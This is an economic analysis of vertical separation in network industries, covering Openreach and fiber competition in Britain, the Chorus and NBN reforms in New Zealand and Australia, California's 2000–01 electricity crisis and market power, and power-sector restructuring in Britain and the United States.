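Ofcom warned that repeated or serious breaches could lead it to consider structural separation. The threat itself may have been useful. Congedo (2015), in *Functional or structural separation to deal with vertical foreclosure effects*, argued that regulators should count deterrence among the benefits of structural separation, since they can threaten it and then settle for less. BT's concessions between July 2016 and March 2017 fit that argument. Congedo also noted that the OECD had come to favour structural separation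 less since 2001. The OECD's revised recommendation of 2011 gave more weight to conduct rules and to how separation affects investment.

### Fiber and the rival builders

Full fiber, which runs all the way to the building, reached 6% of British homes in 2018 and 78% by early 2026, according to TelecomTV's *Ofcom finds even ground with FTTX update*. Openreach had reached more than 22 million properties and planned to reach 25 million by the end of 2026.

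Since 2016 Ofcom has tried to get competitors to build their own networks instead of renting BT's. It does this mainly by requiring Openreach to rent out its ducts and poles, which spares competitors most of the digging. Ofcom's *Promoting competition and investment in fibre networks* (2026), the review that sets the rules until March 2031, reports that there are probably more than 100 new fiber builders, or altnets. Their networks reached 15.4 million premises by July 2025, about 48% of the total. The cable company Virgin Media O2 also competes with Openreach, and 74% of premises had a choice of network.

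How much that figure had risen is less clear. The review gives 30% for 2021, but Ofcom's chief executive gave investors an earlier figure of 50% on the day the review appeared, according to the transcript, *Promoting Competition & Investment in Fibre Networks* (Ofcom, 2026). Choice grew a great deal on either figure.

Many of the altnets may not survive. More than 38% of the premises that could buy Openreach's fiber had done so by the end of 2025. Take-up varies widely among altnets, but for some it is much lower, which raises their cost per customer. If running fiber past a home costs £300, the cost per customer is about £790 at 38% take-up and £2,000 at 15%. Openreach also starts with BT as a large customer and long-standing contracts with the other big retailers. Enders Analysis' *Telecoms Access Review (TAR)* (2026) described the altnets as struggling to find a sustainable model, and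 Ofcom expects many to merge. Altnets had also asked for fairer prices for ducts and poles, but ISPreview's *Ofcom set out 2026 market review changes to boost UK gigabit broadband* (2026) doubted at first glance that Ofcom had met all their demands.

In September 2026 Ofcom blocked a discount that Openreach wanted to offer retailers. *Ofcom blocks Openreach wholesale rebate deal* (Baldock, 2026) reports that retailers would have received £35 for each customer new to Openreach's network and £9.50 a month off the rent for 18 to 30 months. That comes to between £206 and £320 per customer. Ofcom objected that the discount targeted the customers that altnets, the smaller rival networks, most needed, while leaving everyone else's price unchanged, and that altnets might not recover their costs if they matched it. It allowed other, smaller discounts, which Ofcom (2026) had argued in July were unlikely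 to keep reasonably efficient networks from competing.

The ban makes some broadband more expensive today in the hope that competition will make it cheaper later, which won't happen if the altnets collapse anyway. It also addresses a problem that separation cannot solve, because Openreach was trying to win customers from other networks and would have the same reason to do so if it were fully independent.

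### New Zealand splits Telecom

New Zealand had already tried functional separation. In 2008 it made Telecom, the incumbent, divide itself into network, wholesale and retail units. The next year a new government offered about NZ$1.5 billion to help build fiber to 75% of the population, and it wanted partners that did not sell to the public. Telecom would therefore have to give up its retail business if it wanted a leading part in the fiber program.

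Telecom's shareholders voted for the split in October 2011. The network company, Chorus, kept the copper lines and received contracts for about 70% of the area in the program's first stage. Telecom kept the retail and mobile businesses and later renamed itself Spark. Three smaller companies, owned by local electricity companies and the city of Christchurch, built fiber in the remaining towns. The government put NZ$929 million into Chorus's share of the first stage, on terms that cost Chorus very little in the early years.

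The government later extended the program, which had reached 87% of the population by the end of 2022. About 70% of the homes and businesses that could order fiber had done so. Britain was well behind, with full-fiber coverage at 57% of homes in 2023, according to Ofcom's *Telecoms Access Review 2026* (2024).

Disputes over wholesale prices continued after the split. While Chorus was building fiber, most of its income came from renting out copper lines, at about NZ$45 a month for a line with broadband. In November 2013 the Commerce Commission, the competition regulator, compared prices in other countries and decided to cut the price to about NZ$34, starting in December 2014. Chorus warned that the cut would leave it about NZ$1 billion short and that it might not be able to finish the fiber network. The government considered overruling the commission but could not find enough votes in Parliament.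 Chorus stopped paying dividends. In December 2015 the commission completed a full cost model and raised the price to about NZ$41.

Each side had a reasonable case. Retailers objected to making copper customers pay for a fiber network that many of them couldn't yet use. Chorus had signed a long construction contract while a regulator was still deciding what most of its revenue would be. Before the split, one part of Telecom would have paid high wholesale prices to another, but afterwards Telecom was a customer with good reason to want lower prices. Separation therefore made the argument over price more open, but the commission still had to settle it.

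Since 2022 the commission has capped Chorus's total fiber revenue. Chorus may recover its operating costs, taxes and depreciation and earn a set return on the value of its network. That value includes losses from the early years, when Chorus had built lines but had few customers on them. Including these losses raises prices, but it also shows investors that the regulator will not ignore the cost of building a network once it succeeds. The three smaller fiber companies must publish their finances but have no revenue cap. Chorus can withdraw copper service where fiber is available if it follows rules that protect customers.

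### Australia builds a new network

Australia's government went furthest. In April 2009, after a tender for a private network had failed, it announced that it would set up a company, NBN Co, to build the National Broadband Network. NBN Co would sell only to retailers. The network would bring fiber to 90% of premises and wireless or satellite service to the rest, in eight years and for up to A$43 billion.

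NBN Co needed customers, and Telstra, the incumbent, had most of them. In 2011 Telstra agreed to rent out its ducts and move its customers to the new network as NBN Co reached them, in a deal worth about A$11 billion to Telstra. Optus, Telstra's largest competitor, agreed to close its cable network for about A$800 million. The government separated Telstra's retail business from the fixed network, and it also paid to remove one of the few alternatives to that network.

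Construction was slow, and the government changed in 2013. A review for the new government estimated that finishing the fiber plan would cost A$73 billion. It recommended a plan that it expected to cost A$41 billion, which would run fiber only to street cabinets in many areas and use Telstra's old copper and cable for the last stretch. By 2018 the estimate for this plan had risen to A$51 billion. NBN Co announced a A$4.5 billion upgrade in 2020, mostly to take fiber further into areas that had just received the cheaper technology. Governments added A$2.4 billion in 2022 and up to A$3 billion in 2025, aiming to replace most of the remaining copper connections by 2030.

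Australia may have paid for two networks to get one, but nobody knows what the fiber plan would have cost in the end, and the A$73 billion estimate came from a review commissioned by a government that had campaigned against it. The cheaper mix of technologies did give many homes faster service sooner. The clearer lesson is that a state-owned network has no retail business to favor, but an election can change the technology it uses.

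NBN Co's two-part pricing caused a different problem by encouraging retailers to buy too little capacity. Retailers paid a monthly fee for each line, plus a charge for the capacity their customers shared, initially A$20 a month per megabit per second. Suppose a retailer's 1,000 customers together need 1,000 megabits per second on a busy evening. Buying all of it costs A$20 per customer each month. Buying only 700 saves A$6 per customer, a large sum in a business with thin margins, but slows everyone's connection at busy times. Many retailers did this, and customers complained. Extra traffic cost NBN Co far less than A$20 per megabit per second, so the capacity charge was much too high.

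NBN Co charged so much partly because the government wanted a commercial return, which let the government treat the project as an investment instead of ordinary spending. The company cut the charge several times. In 2023 the Australian competition regulator accepted terms that removed it immediately for faster plans and phased it out for slower ones by mid-2026. Cheap rural service depends on profits from the cities, so since 2021 the owners of competing fast networks have had to pay a levy of about A$7 a month on each active line. The levy may be a fair way to pay for rural lines, but it makes competing with NBN Co harder.

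| | Britain | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the main network | BT, through a separate company | Chorus, which has no retail business | The state |
| Money for fiber | Mostly private | Private, with cheap public capital | Public money and NBN Co's borrowing |
| Rival fixed networks | Cable and more than 100 fiber builders | Few | Few, and they pay a levy |
| Result | Full fiber to 78% of homes by early 2026 | Full fiber to 87% of the population by 2022 | A mix of technologies, with copper being replaced until about 2030 |

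### What the critics predicted

Most economists who studied functional separation in its early years opposed it. *Vertical Separation of Telecommunications Networks*, from around 2009, examined Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Italy and Sweden. It concluded that separation would probably impose significant costs without measurably increasing the share of people with broadband, and that in theory it would discourage investment in new technology. But Openreach was about three years old at the time and New Zealand's functional separation about one, so the study came too early to test a prediction about fiber, which takes a decade to build.

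Sidak and Vassallo had more years of data for *Did Separating Openreach from British Telecom Benefit Consumers?* (2015). They found that the separation had probably lowered prices, but that lower investment and less satisfied customers outweighed the gain. In 2010 a broadband subscription cost $24.71 a month in Britain and an average of $28.81 in the other OECD countries. The British price was also lower than their model predicted from incomes, computer ownership and other differences between countries.

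The model used data from 34 countries for 2008 to 2010, after Openreach had opened. British broadband was cheap in 2010, but without earlier data the model cannot show that Openreach lowered the price. Competitors were also installing their own equipment in BT's exchanges in those years, which could have lowered prices too. The United States had no such separation, and its price was even lower, at $19.95.

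Sidak and Vassallo's estimate of demand is weaker. Like Grajek and Röller, they relied on an outside influence, or instrument, and they used average prices in countries with similar incomes. Economists usually want an instrument to score at least 10 on a standard test of strength, and this one scored 4.99. They estimated that a 1% price increase reduces subscriptions by 1.9%, but the standard error was 3.2, so the estimate is compatible with almost any response, including none. British subscriptions per household had grown by 92% since 2005, slightly more than the 87% average elsewhere.

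Sidak and Vassallo had a stronger case about investment. Britain was behind on fiber in 2015 and for several years afterward. They attributed this to separation, but Britain then built fiber very quickly under a stricter form of separation. Functional separation may have slowed investment in its first decade, but it cannot have made rapid building impossible.

The funding for this research is only partly known. The abstract of the five-country study and the author note in Sidak and Vassallo's paper do not name a sponsor, though Sidak chairs Criterion Economics, a consultancy. Oxera's *Separating incumbents* (2009), which drew on Oxera's own work for Portugal's telecom regulator, was more balanced than either. Oxera agreed that separation is costly and can weaken the incentive to invest, but expected the price of access and the regulator's allowed return to matter a great deal too. Later events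 in all three countries support this view.

### Public money, returns and rivals

New Zealand provides the best evidence that public money helps get fiber built. Chorus and three smaller companies built on a schedule agreed with the government, using low-cost capital, and fiber reached most of New Zealand years before it reached most of Britain. The smaller companies had no telephone retail business to give up, which suggests that the contracts and money did more than splitting Telecom, though the money also persuaded Telecom to split. In Britain, most of the building was commercial, and the government's £5 billion program, Project Gigabit, mainly serves places that companies would not otherwise reach. Australia spent the most public money, but much of it went to an inferior network.

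The allowed return seems to have mattered in Britain. In 2021 Ofcom limited its price cap on broadband lines largely to one basic product and left faster ones uncapped. To try to solve the commitment problem, it also promised BT a "fair bet", the chance to earn more than its cost of capital over the whole life of the fiber investment, even if Ofcom later returns to cost-based prices. Full-fiber coverage grew by about six percentage points a year between 2018 and 2021, and by almost thirteen a year from then until July 2025. The timing of this acceleration fits the new pricing rules better than legal separation, which dates from 2017. But networks take years to plan, and a temporary tax break for investment also began in 2021.

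The effect of rival networks is harder to measure. In 2021 Ofcom divided the country into areas where it thought lasting competition was possible and areas where it did not. By July 2025 full fiber reached 80% of premises in the first group and 71% in the second, a smaller gap than one might expect if competition were the main cause of the buildout. However, rivals also covered 49% of premises in the second group, and most of the subsidies went there. Rivals gave customers a choice that New Zealand's program did not, and they did it without waiting for BT to invest.

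Spain's regulator considered functional separation too interventionist, but it did make the incumbent, Telefónica, open its ducts to competitors. By the European Commission's count, fiber reached about three quarters of Spanish homes in 2018, compared with 6% in Britain. Separation was therefore not necessary for a fast fiber rollout. Its benefit is more likely to be better treatment of competitors that have to rent the incumbent's network, which is the problem Ofcom set out to fix in 2005.

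## California's electricity crisis

While telephone regulators separated the network from the company that sold service over it, California separated its electric utilities from most of the power plants that had supplied them. The reform took effect in 1998. Within three years, one of the state's two largest utilities was bankrupt and the state government was buying power to maintain the electricity supply.

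### The 1996 design

Before California reformed its electricity industry, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric each generated, transmitted and sold power in its own territory. Together they supplied about three quarters of the state's electricity. The California Public Utilities Commission set their prices, which were among the highest in the country. Industrial customers wanted access to the cheap power available elsewhere in the West, where generating capacity exceeded demand by about 20%. In *California's Electricity Crisis* (2001), the economist Paul Joskow traces the reform that followed.

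The utilities began by selling power plants. The state ordered PG&E and Edison to sell at least half of their fossil-fuel plants. All three utilities eventually sold every fossil-fuel plant they owned in California, and five independent companies bought the gas-fired ones. The utilities kept their nuclear and hydroelectric plants and their wires, but a new nonprofit, the Independent System Operator, took over running the transmission grid.

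The utilities then had to buy their customers' power on spot markets, which sell power for delivery within about a day. Most trading took place at the Power Exchange, another new nonprofit, which held an auction for each hour of the following day. In 1999 the utilities asked for permission to sign long-term contracts at fixed prices. The commission refused at first and later restricted the contracts so tightly that the utilities bought little power in advance.

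Retail prices, meanwhile, stayed frozen at their 1996 level for up to four years, with a 10% cut for households and small businesses. The freeze left the utilities about $65 for each megawatt-hour they sold. (A megawatt-hour is slightly more than an average American home uses in a month.) Officials expected wholesale prices of $25 to $30, and the freeze was supposed to help the utilities by letting them use the difference to pay off old investments, such as nuclear plants, that competition would make unprofitable. According to Joskow, nobody raised the possibility that the wholesale price might exceed the frozen one.

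Officials also expected most customers to switch to competing retailers, which would have left the utilities with much less power to buy. Customers accounting for only about 12% of demand switched. For two years this hardly mattered, because wholesale prices stayed close to the forecasts.

### From $30 to $400

The table shows average wholesale prices per megawatt-hour, from Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak's *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002). The last column is their estimate of what the price would have been if every generator had offered its power at cost.

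| Month | Price in 1999 | Price in 2000 | Competitive price in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $24 | $120 | $54 |
| July | $29 | $106 | $59 |
| August | $32 | $166 | $76 |
| September | $34 | $115 | $77 |
| October | $48 | $102 | $68 |

PG&E and Edison were soon losing money on every megawatt-hour they bought at auction. On June 14, 2000, PG&E cut off power to about 100,000 customers in San Francisco, the first such interruption in its history, according to *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen, 2001), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. San Diego's utility had finished paying off its old investments in 1999, so its price freeze had already ended. Its customers now paid about three times the previous summer's price for power, and they protested until the legislature froze their prices again in September. The commission refused to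 lift the freeze for PG&E and Edison.

Officials hoped for relief in the autumn, when Californians use less air conditioning. But an unusual number of power plants were out of service from November until May, at times removing about 35% of the capacity on the system operator's grid. The owners said the plants had worn out over the summer or needed new pollution controls, while state officials suspected the owners of deliberately creating a shortage. By mid-December the utilities were paying almost $400 per megawatt-hour, and by the end of the month they were losing about $50 million a day. They ended the year with roughly $12 billion in power costs that they had not recovered from customers.

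In January 2001 PG&E and Edison stopped paying their bills. Generators grew less willing to sell to them for fear of never being paid, according to Resources' *Drawing Lessons from the California Power Crisis*. For a few weeks, some plants kept supplying California only because of emergency orders from the federal government and the courts. The system operator ordered rolling blackouts several times in January and again in March. The Power Exchange closed on January 31.

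The state's Department of Water Resources took over buying power. It spent about $8 billion by the end of May and signed contracts lasting up to 20 years, which committed it to roughly $50 billion more. California also authorized a $13 billion bond issue to pay for power. In March the commission finally raised retail prices by about 40%, but PG&E still filed for bankruptcy on April 6.

Prices fell in June. The weather was mild, gas was cheaper, customers were using less power and many plants were running again. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power prices, also extended a price cap to the whole West. By late September the spot price was around $30, and the state had gone the summer without another rolling blackout (Weisenmiller, McClary and colleagues, *California*, 2001). By then, California had committed to long-term contracts at much higher prices.

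### Drought, gas and pollution permits

Part of the price increase would have happened under any design. Dry weather in the Northwest left less hydroelectric power for California to import. Average imports in late summer fell from 6,764 megawatts in 1999 to 3,627 in 2000, according to Borenstein and colleagues. Total demand grew by only 6%, but fossil-fuel plants in California had to produce 76% more.

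Those plants also became more expensive to run. The price generators paid for natural gas rose from about $3.50 per thousand cubic feet in April 2000 to more than $6 in November. Plants around Los Angeles needed tradable permits to emit nitrogen oxides, which help cause smog, and the price of a permit rose almost tenfold between April and September. For a typical gas-fired plant, the permits added $30 to $40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour.

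Almost no new power plants had opened in California since the early 1990s. Joskow attributes this first to a surplus of generating capacity, then to years of debate over restructuring, when investors did not know how they would be paid, and finally to slow permitting. The debate therefore delayed investment before restructuring began, although the surplus would probably have discouraged building for some of those years anyway.

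### How withholding pays

Generators could also raise the price by producing less. Almost all customers paid prices that did not change from hour to hour, so they had no reason to use less power when it became scarce. Power is very expensive to store, and a plant cannot produce much beyond its capacity. Borenstein (2002), in *The Trouble With Electricity Markets*, attributes the market's extreme swings to this combination.

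Suppose a generator has 1,000 megawatts of capacity and a cost of $30 per megawatt-hour. If it offers all of its capacity, the market price is $50 and it makes a profit of 1,000 × $20, or $20,000 an hour. If it withholds 200 megawatts, buyers turn to more expensive plants and the price rises to $80. Its profit is then 800 × $50, or $40,000 an hour, twice as much as before, and it can do this without colluding with other generators.

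Now suppose it has already sold 800 megawatts under contract at $50. It still earns $20,000 if it offers everything. If it withholds 200 megawatts, it produces only what it owes its contract customers and has nothing left to sell at $80. It earns 800 × $20, or $16,000, so withholding no longer pays.

| Power sold in advance at $50 | Profit from offering everything | Profit from withholding 200 MW |
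|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 400 MW | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| 667 MW | $20,000 | about $20,000 |
| 800 MW | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| 1,000 MW | $20,000 | $10,000 |

In this example, contracts covering two thirds of the generator's capacity are enough to remove the incentive. In the last row, the generator has promised more than it produces, so it has to buy the missing 200 megawatts at the $80 price it caused.

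This problem does not show up in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Based on the capacity figures that Borenstein and colleagues list for July 1999, and ignoring the many small owners, the index is only about 600, a third of the level that US agencies consider highly concentrated. But on a hot afternoon, when competing plants are running at full capacity, even a company with less than a tenth of the market can raise the price. The 200 megawatts in the example are less than 1% of average demand on the system operator's grid.

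### Measuring market power

To find out how much generators had raised prices, Borenstein and colleagues estimated the competitive price for every hour from June 1998 to October 2000. They ranked California's fossil-fuel plants by running cost, including fuel, maintenance and pollution permits. They then subtracted imports and the output of nuclear, hydroelectric and similar plants from each hour's demand. The competitive price was the running cost of the most expensive fossil-fuel plant needed to meet the remaining demand. Because plants break down unpredictably, the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times for each hour, with different plants out of service, and took the average.

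California's wholesale electricity spending from June to October rose from $2.04 billion in 1999 to $8.98 billion in 2000. An estimated 59% of the increase was due to market power and 21% to higher production costs. The remaining 20% was extra profit that owners of cheap plants would have earned even in a competitive market, because the most expensive plant running sets the price for all of them. Market power accounted for about half of all spending that summer. Most of that money moved from buyers to sellers, since running expensive plants in place of cheaper ones wasted only about $350 million.

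As economic theory predicts, the estimated effect of market power was close to zero from December to April, when demand was low and rivers were full, so the method probably does not omit a large ordinary cost. Most of the assumptions Borenstein and colleagues made would also tend to understate market power. But their figure covers every departure from competitive prices, including those caused by confusion and bad judgment. Joskow and Edward Kahn used a different analysis and reached a different but also large estimate, attributing about a third of the wholesale price from June to September to market power.

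Even so, market power cannot explain the whole collapse. Retail prices were frozen at $65, and the estimated competitive price averaged about $67 over those five months, so PG&E and Edison would have come close to breaking even on power that summer in a competitive market. By December, gas and permits had become so expensive that few gas-fired plants could cover their costs at $150. The utilities would therefore have lost heavily that winter even if every generator had sold at cost.

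### False trades and the price of gas

Manipulation caused some of those costs. FERC investigated companies including Enron, the Houston energy trader that collapsed in December 2001. FERC staff found that many of the companies' trading strategies broke market rules, and described many of Enron's as gaming based on price manipulation and falsified information.

FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), a summary of the findings, reports that Enron's online trading platform made more than $500 million in profit over two years. The platform showed Enron market conditions that its competitors could not see. Enron could afford to lose money moving the price in a thinly traded market for actual power or gas, because it made more on financial contracts tied to that price. The platform also encouraged wash trades, in which two parties sell each other the same thing to make a market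 look busier than it is.

Gas traders misreported their deals to the publications that compiled price indexes, and one company's rapid trading at Topock, on the California border, substantially raised gas prices throughout the state. In *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets*, Donald Gelinas (2003), a FERC official, told the commission that gas at the border cost far more than gas elsewhere plus the cost of transporting it. Borenstein and colleagues had used published gas prices to calculate generators' costs, so some of what they counted as higher production costs may have been the result of fraud. The true competitive price may have been lower than they estimated.

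Manipulation raised prices, but it was also a result of the shortage and the market's design. FERC staff concluded that attempts at manipulation would have failed without the market's underlying problems. FERC's own price cap was also easy to evade. The cap, set in December 2000, was $150, but sellers could exceed it if their costs justified a higher price. A trader's costs included what it had paid for the power, so a generator could sell to a trader at a high price and the trader could resell above the cap.

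### Contracts in place of common ownership

A utility that owns power plants and sells electricity at fixed retail prices is in much the same position as the generator with contracts. If it withholds power and the wholesale price rises, it pays the higher price for any power it has to buy. Its customers' bills stay the same, so it gains only on surplus power it sells to others.

*Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia, 2008) tested how much generators' supply commitments affect competition. It compared California with New England and with PJM, a market covering much of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C. In PJM, most utilities had kept their plants and still had to serve retail customers. In New England, utilities had sold most of their plants, but many generators had contracts to supply those utilities. California's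 independent generators had few commitments of either kind.

The researchers simulated a range of prices for each market. At the bottom of the range, every generator sells at cost. At the top, each large company chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the others produce. The number and size of the generating companies predicted actual prices well only when the researchers took retail obligations and contracts into account. They also simulated New England and PJM as if regulators had prevented such commitments, as California's did. Prices would have been far higher than they were, and generators would have withheld so much cheap power that the waste from using more expensive plants would have exceeded 45% of production costs.

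These are simulations, so the exact numbers depend on assumptions about how companies would have behaved in a market that never existed. If there had been no contracts, regulators in New England and PJM would probably have capped prices long before they reached the simulated levels. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because it follows from the same arithmetic as the withholding example.

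Contracts restrain a generator only if it signs them before it can profit from a shortage. A generator that expects to sell at $80 on the spot market will not agree to a contract at $50. California's government faced this problem in 2001, when it negotiated its contracts in the middle of the crisis. Those contracts probably reduced the incentive to withhold power afterwards, but customers paid high prices under them for years.

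Similarly, a cloud company that has already sold most of its AI chips' time at fixed prices gains little by making chips scarce, whoever owns it. A law that separated cloud companies from model developers and also canceled their long-term contracts would remove that restraint.

### What failed in California

*Rethinking Electricity Restructuring*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes the poor results to problems inherent in the reforms and recommends abandoning them altogether. Joskow instead blames the way California carried out its reform, along with bad luck and a slow response from officials. Farmer and colleagues go further and say that deregulation did not fail, because it "was never achieved".

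Comparisons within the West support Joskow. Drought and expensive gas affected the whole region, but the economist James Sweeney points out that most other western utilities had long-term contracts for most of the power they bought. Municipal utilities in Los Angeles and Sacramento, which were outside the reform, also had fewer problems. Many of these utilities still owned power plants, however, so these comparisons don't rule out separation as a partial cause. New England is a better comparison because its utilities had sold most of their plants, and it avoided a collapse like California's.

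San Diego helps to separate the effects of the price freeze from those of the lack of contracts. Its utility had sold its fossil-fuel plants and bought power on the spot market, but at first it could pass its costs on to customers. That protected the utility and gave customers a reason to use less power, and they cut their use slightly. Farmer and colleagues think a similar drop across the state would have prevented some of the disruption. But the higher bills were politically unsustainable, and the freeze returned within months. Ending the freeze elsewhere would probably have kept PG&E solvent for longer, but without contracts it would have exposed millions more people to the same increases.

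California's regulators had some reason to distrust long-term contracts. In the 1980s the state had made its utilities sign expensive ones with small and renewable power producers, and those contracts helped cause the high prices that led to the reform. The regulators also expected wholesale prices to stay low. But the utilities had given up their main protection against expensive power by selling their plants, and the commission kept them from replacing it with long-term contracts. According to Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001), no other electricity reform had combined complete reliance on a short-term market with unregulated wholesale prices and fixed retail prices.

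Separation was therefore necessary for this crisis but not sufficient to cause it. It created independent generators that profited from high prices and utilities that had to pay those prices. If most of their power had been under contract, the utilities could have survived a bad year, and the generators would have had much less reason to make it worse.

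## Effects of separating generation from the grid

England and Wales separated their power plants from the grid in 1990, eight years before California's reform took effect. More than a dozen other American states followed around the same time as California, and the European Union tightened its own separation rules in 2009. Most of these places avoided a collapse like California's, so their records are a better guide to what separation does in ordinary years. Power plants usually became cheaper to run, but customers often received little of the saving.

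### One grid and two sellers in England and Wales

Until 1990 the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board generated and transmitted the public electricity supply in England and Wales. On March 31 of that year the government split it into a grid company, National Grid, and three generating companies. National Power had 50% of the capacity, PowerGen 30% and Nuclear Electric almost all the rest.

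Evans and Green (2003) explain in *Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall after 1998?* that the government made National Power so large because it hoped the company could absorb the risks of nuclear power. The government then withdrew the reactors from the sale in November 1989, when it was too late to restructure the other companies. The new industry scored about 3,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, making it as concentrated as a market with 2.6 equal-sized firms.

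The generators sold into a compulsory market called the Pool. Each day they submitted bids, and software chose the cheapest combination of plants that would meet demand in each half-hour. The most expensive plant needed set the price for all of them. Nuclear reactors run almost continuously whatever the price, so National Power and PowerGen usually set the price.

Available plants also earned a capacity payment, equal to the probability of a shortage multiplied by the net value of avoiding one. If that value was £3,000 per megawatt-hour, a 0.1% risk of a shortage added £3 per megawatt-hour. A company that declared one plant unavailable made a shortage more likely, which raised the payment for its other plants.

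Pool prices were lower than expected in the first year but then rose significantly. By July 1993 the industry's regulator had concluded that prices exceeded the two major generators' avoidable costs, which are the costs the companies would save by closing plants. In February 1994 the two companies promised to dispose of 6 gigawatts of generating capacity and to cap prices for two years, and in return the regulator did not refer them to the competition authority.

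The sales increased competition less than their size suggests. Both companies leased their plants to the same buyer, Eastern Electricity, which agreed to pay them £6 for every megawatt-hour the plants generated. The fee added to Eastern's running costs, so Eastern bid higher. The sellers gained from both the fee and the higher Pool price.

High prices also attracted new companies, which built gas-fired plants. Separation probably helped them enter, since National Grid had very few plants of its own to protect. But keeping the closed coal plants running would arguably have cost less than building and running the new gas plants. *Electricity liberalisation in Britain* (Newbery, 2004) concludes that the two dominant generators supported rising margins and induced excessive entry.

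Competition increased more slowly than the number of sellers. Sweeting (2007), in *Market Power In The England And Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995-2000*, found that from the beginning of 1997 the two largest generators could each have made more money by producing more, given what their rivals were bidding. Companies competing hard would have increased their output. The low output was consistent with tacit collusion, in which each company holds back because it expects the others to do the same.

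In the late 1990s National Power and PowerGen each had to sell another 4 gigawatts of generating capacity in exchange for permission to buy a retail electricity business. In March 2001 the government replaced the Pool with a system in which generators and retailers mostly trade directly. By early 2003 wholesale prices were 40% lower than when the regulator first suggested changing the rules.

Evans and Green used monthly data from April 1996 to September 2002 to test which remedy had lowered prices, but could not determine the answer. If generators responded to market conditions each month, the plant sales and the growth in spare capacity explain most of the fall. If they had been colluding, they may have stopped a few months early because they knew the Pool was about to end, and the new rules would explain the fall. Sweeting's evidence makes collusion more plausible but does not show when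 it ended. In either case, prices fell about a decade after the grid was separated, and only after further reforms.

Separating generation from the grid made Britain's electricity industry more efficient. *The Restructuring and Privatisation of Britain's CEGB* (Newbery and Pollitt, 1997) estimates the gain as a permanent 5% reduction in costs, after subtracting the cost of the reorganization and of building gas plants too early. Privatization happened at the same time, so not all of the gain can be attributed to separation. Prices barely fell in the early years, and most of the gain went to profits.

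### Generators buy retailers

Newbery describes the mergers that followed as trading horizontal for vertical integration. Generation became less concentrated while generators bought retailers, and by the 2010s six large companies both generated electricity and sold it to customers. The grid stayed separate. Household electricity prices rose about 75% after inflation between 2004 and 2014, and many people called for the government to break up the six companies.

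The Competition and Markets Authority investigated for two years and rejected separating generation from retail. In *Modernising the Energy Market* (2016), it reported that wholesale prices had reflected costs, that generators had not made excessive profits, and that owning both businesses gave a company "at most a modest benefit". Independent retailers had won about 13% of households, and two of the six companies had decided on their own to separate most of their generation from retail.

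The authority found the harm in retail instead. About 70% of the six companies' customers were on default tariffs, and a typical customer on such a tariff could have saved around £330 a year by switching. It estimated that households had overpaid by an average of £1.4 billion a year from 2012 to 2015. Splitting generation from retail would not have made customers on default tariffs shop around.

*A waste of energy*, an academic critique of the inquiry, objects that the authority studied wholesale and retail separately, which is a poor way to judge companies that do both. It adds that many new retailers had entered because the government exempted them from some obligations. The second criticism looks stronger in hindsight. When wholesale prices soared in 2021 and 2022, nearly 30 retailers failed, many of them small companies that had bought too little power in advance, as California had forced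 its utilities to do.

### How American power plants changed

Under traditional American regulation, a utility charged customers the cost of supplying them plus a return on its investment. If it cut costs, its profits rose only until the regulator next reset its rates, whereas a plant that sells at a market price keeps the savings.

In *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (2007), Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram measured how restructuring affected costs at fossil-fuel plants between 1981 and 1999. In states that restructured, private utilities' plants cut labor and other nonfuel costs, at the same output, by 3% to 5% relative to private utilities' plants elsewhere, and by 6% to 12% relative to plants owned by governments and cooperatives. The smaller estimate may be too low, because by 1998 every state was at least considering reform and private utilities everywhere had reason to prepare. The larger one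 may partly reflect other differences between private and public owners.

The study is weaker evidence about the effects of separation than people often assume. Plants usually dropped out of the public data when utilities sold them to independent companies, and most sales came after 1998. Much of the measured gain therefore came from utilities that still owned their plants but expected to face competition.

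In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) compared nuclear reactors that utilities sold to independent companies with those they kept, before and after the sales. Utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors. Operating performance at the sold reactors rose by 10%, mainly because outages became shorter. Davis and Wolfram valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year and estimated that it avoided almost 40 million metric tons of carbon dioxide.

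Independent owners have a strong incentive to shorten reactor outages. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that returns to service ten days early produces 240,000 megawatt-hours, worth $14.4 million at $60 each. Fuel costs little, so nearly all of that is profit for an independent owner. A regulated utility would usually have passed the cost of replacement power on to its customers. But the buyers also combined reactors into large fleets, and three companies came to control a third of the country's nuclear capacity, so experience in running many reactors may explain part of the gain.

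### What an independent grid operator adds

When a rule requires power plants and wires to have different owners, someone still has to decide which plants run at any given time. In much of the United States, this is done by an independent system operator, which owns no plants and usually no wires. It collects bids from all the plants in a region, runs the cheapest ones that the lines can accommodate, and controls access to the grid.

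A grid owner can keep its lines but hand over the daily decisions through which it could favor its own power plants. The OECD's *Restructuring Public Utilities for Competition* (2001) calls this arrangement operational separation and treats it as an alternative to separate ownership.

Separation can also save money. Suppose one utility has an idle plant that could produce power for $25 per megawatt-hour while its neighbor runs one that produces it for $40. Moving 100 megawatts of production from the expensive plant to the cheap one saves $1,500 an hour. The two utilities could arrange this themselves, but they would first have to learn each other's costs, agree on a price and reserve space on the lines.

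Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, measured the savings from market dispatch with hourly data on demand, costs, capacity and output. Areas adopted market dispatch at different times between 1999 and 2012, so he could compare those that had just switched with those that had not. Market dispatch cut production costs by 5%. Trade between service areas rose by 25%, the gains from that trade rose by 55%, and the cost of running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle fell by 16%.

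Utilities can join a regional market without selling their plants. In 2005, only two of the ten states in the Midwest's regional market had restructured. Some of the savings credited to separation are therefore available without it, and the United States has not yet achieved all of them. When the American Economic Association interviewed Cicala about his results, local utilities still dispatched the plants that produced about 25% of the country's electricity.

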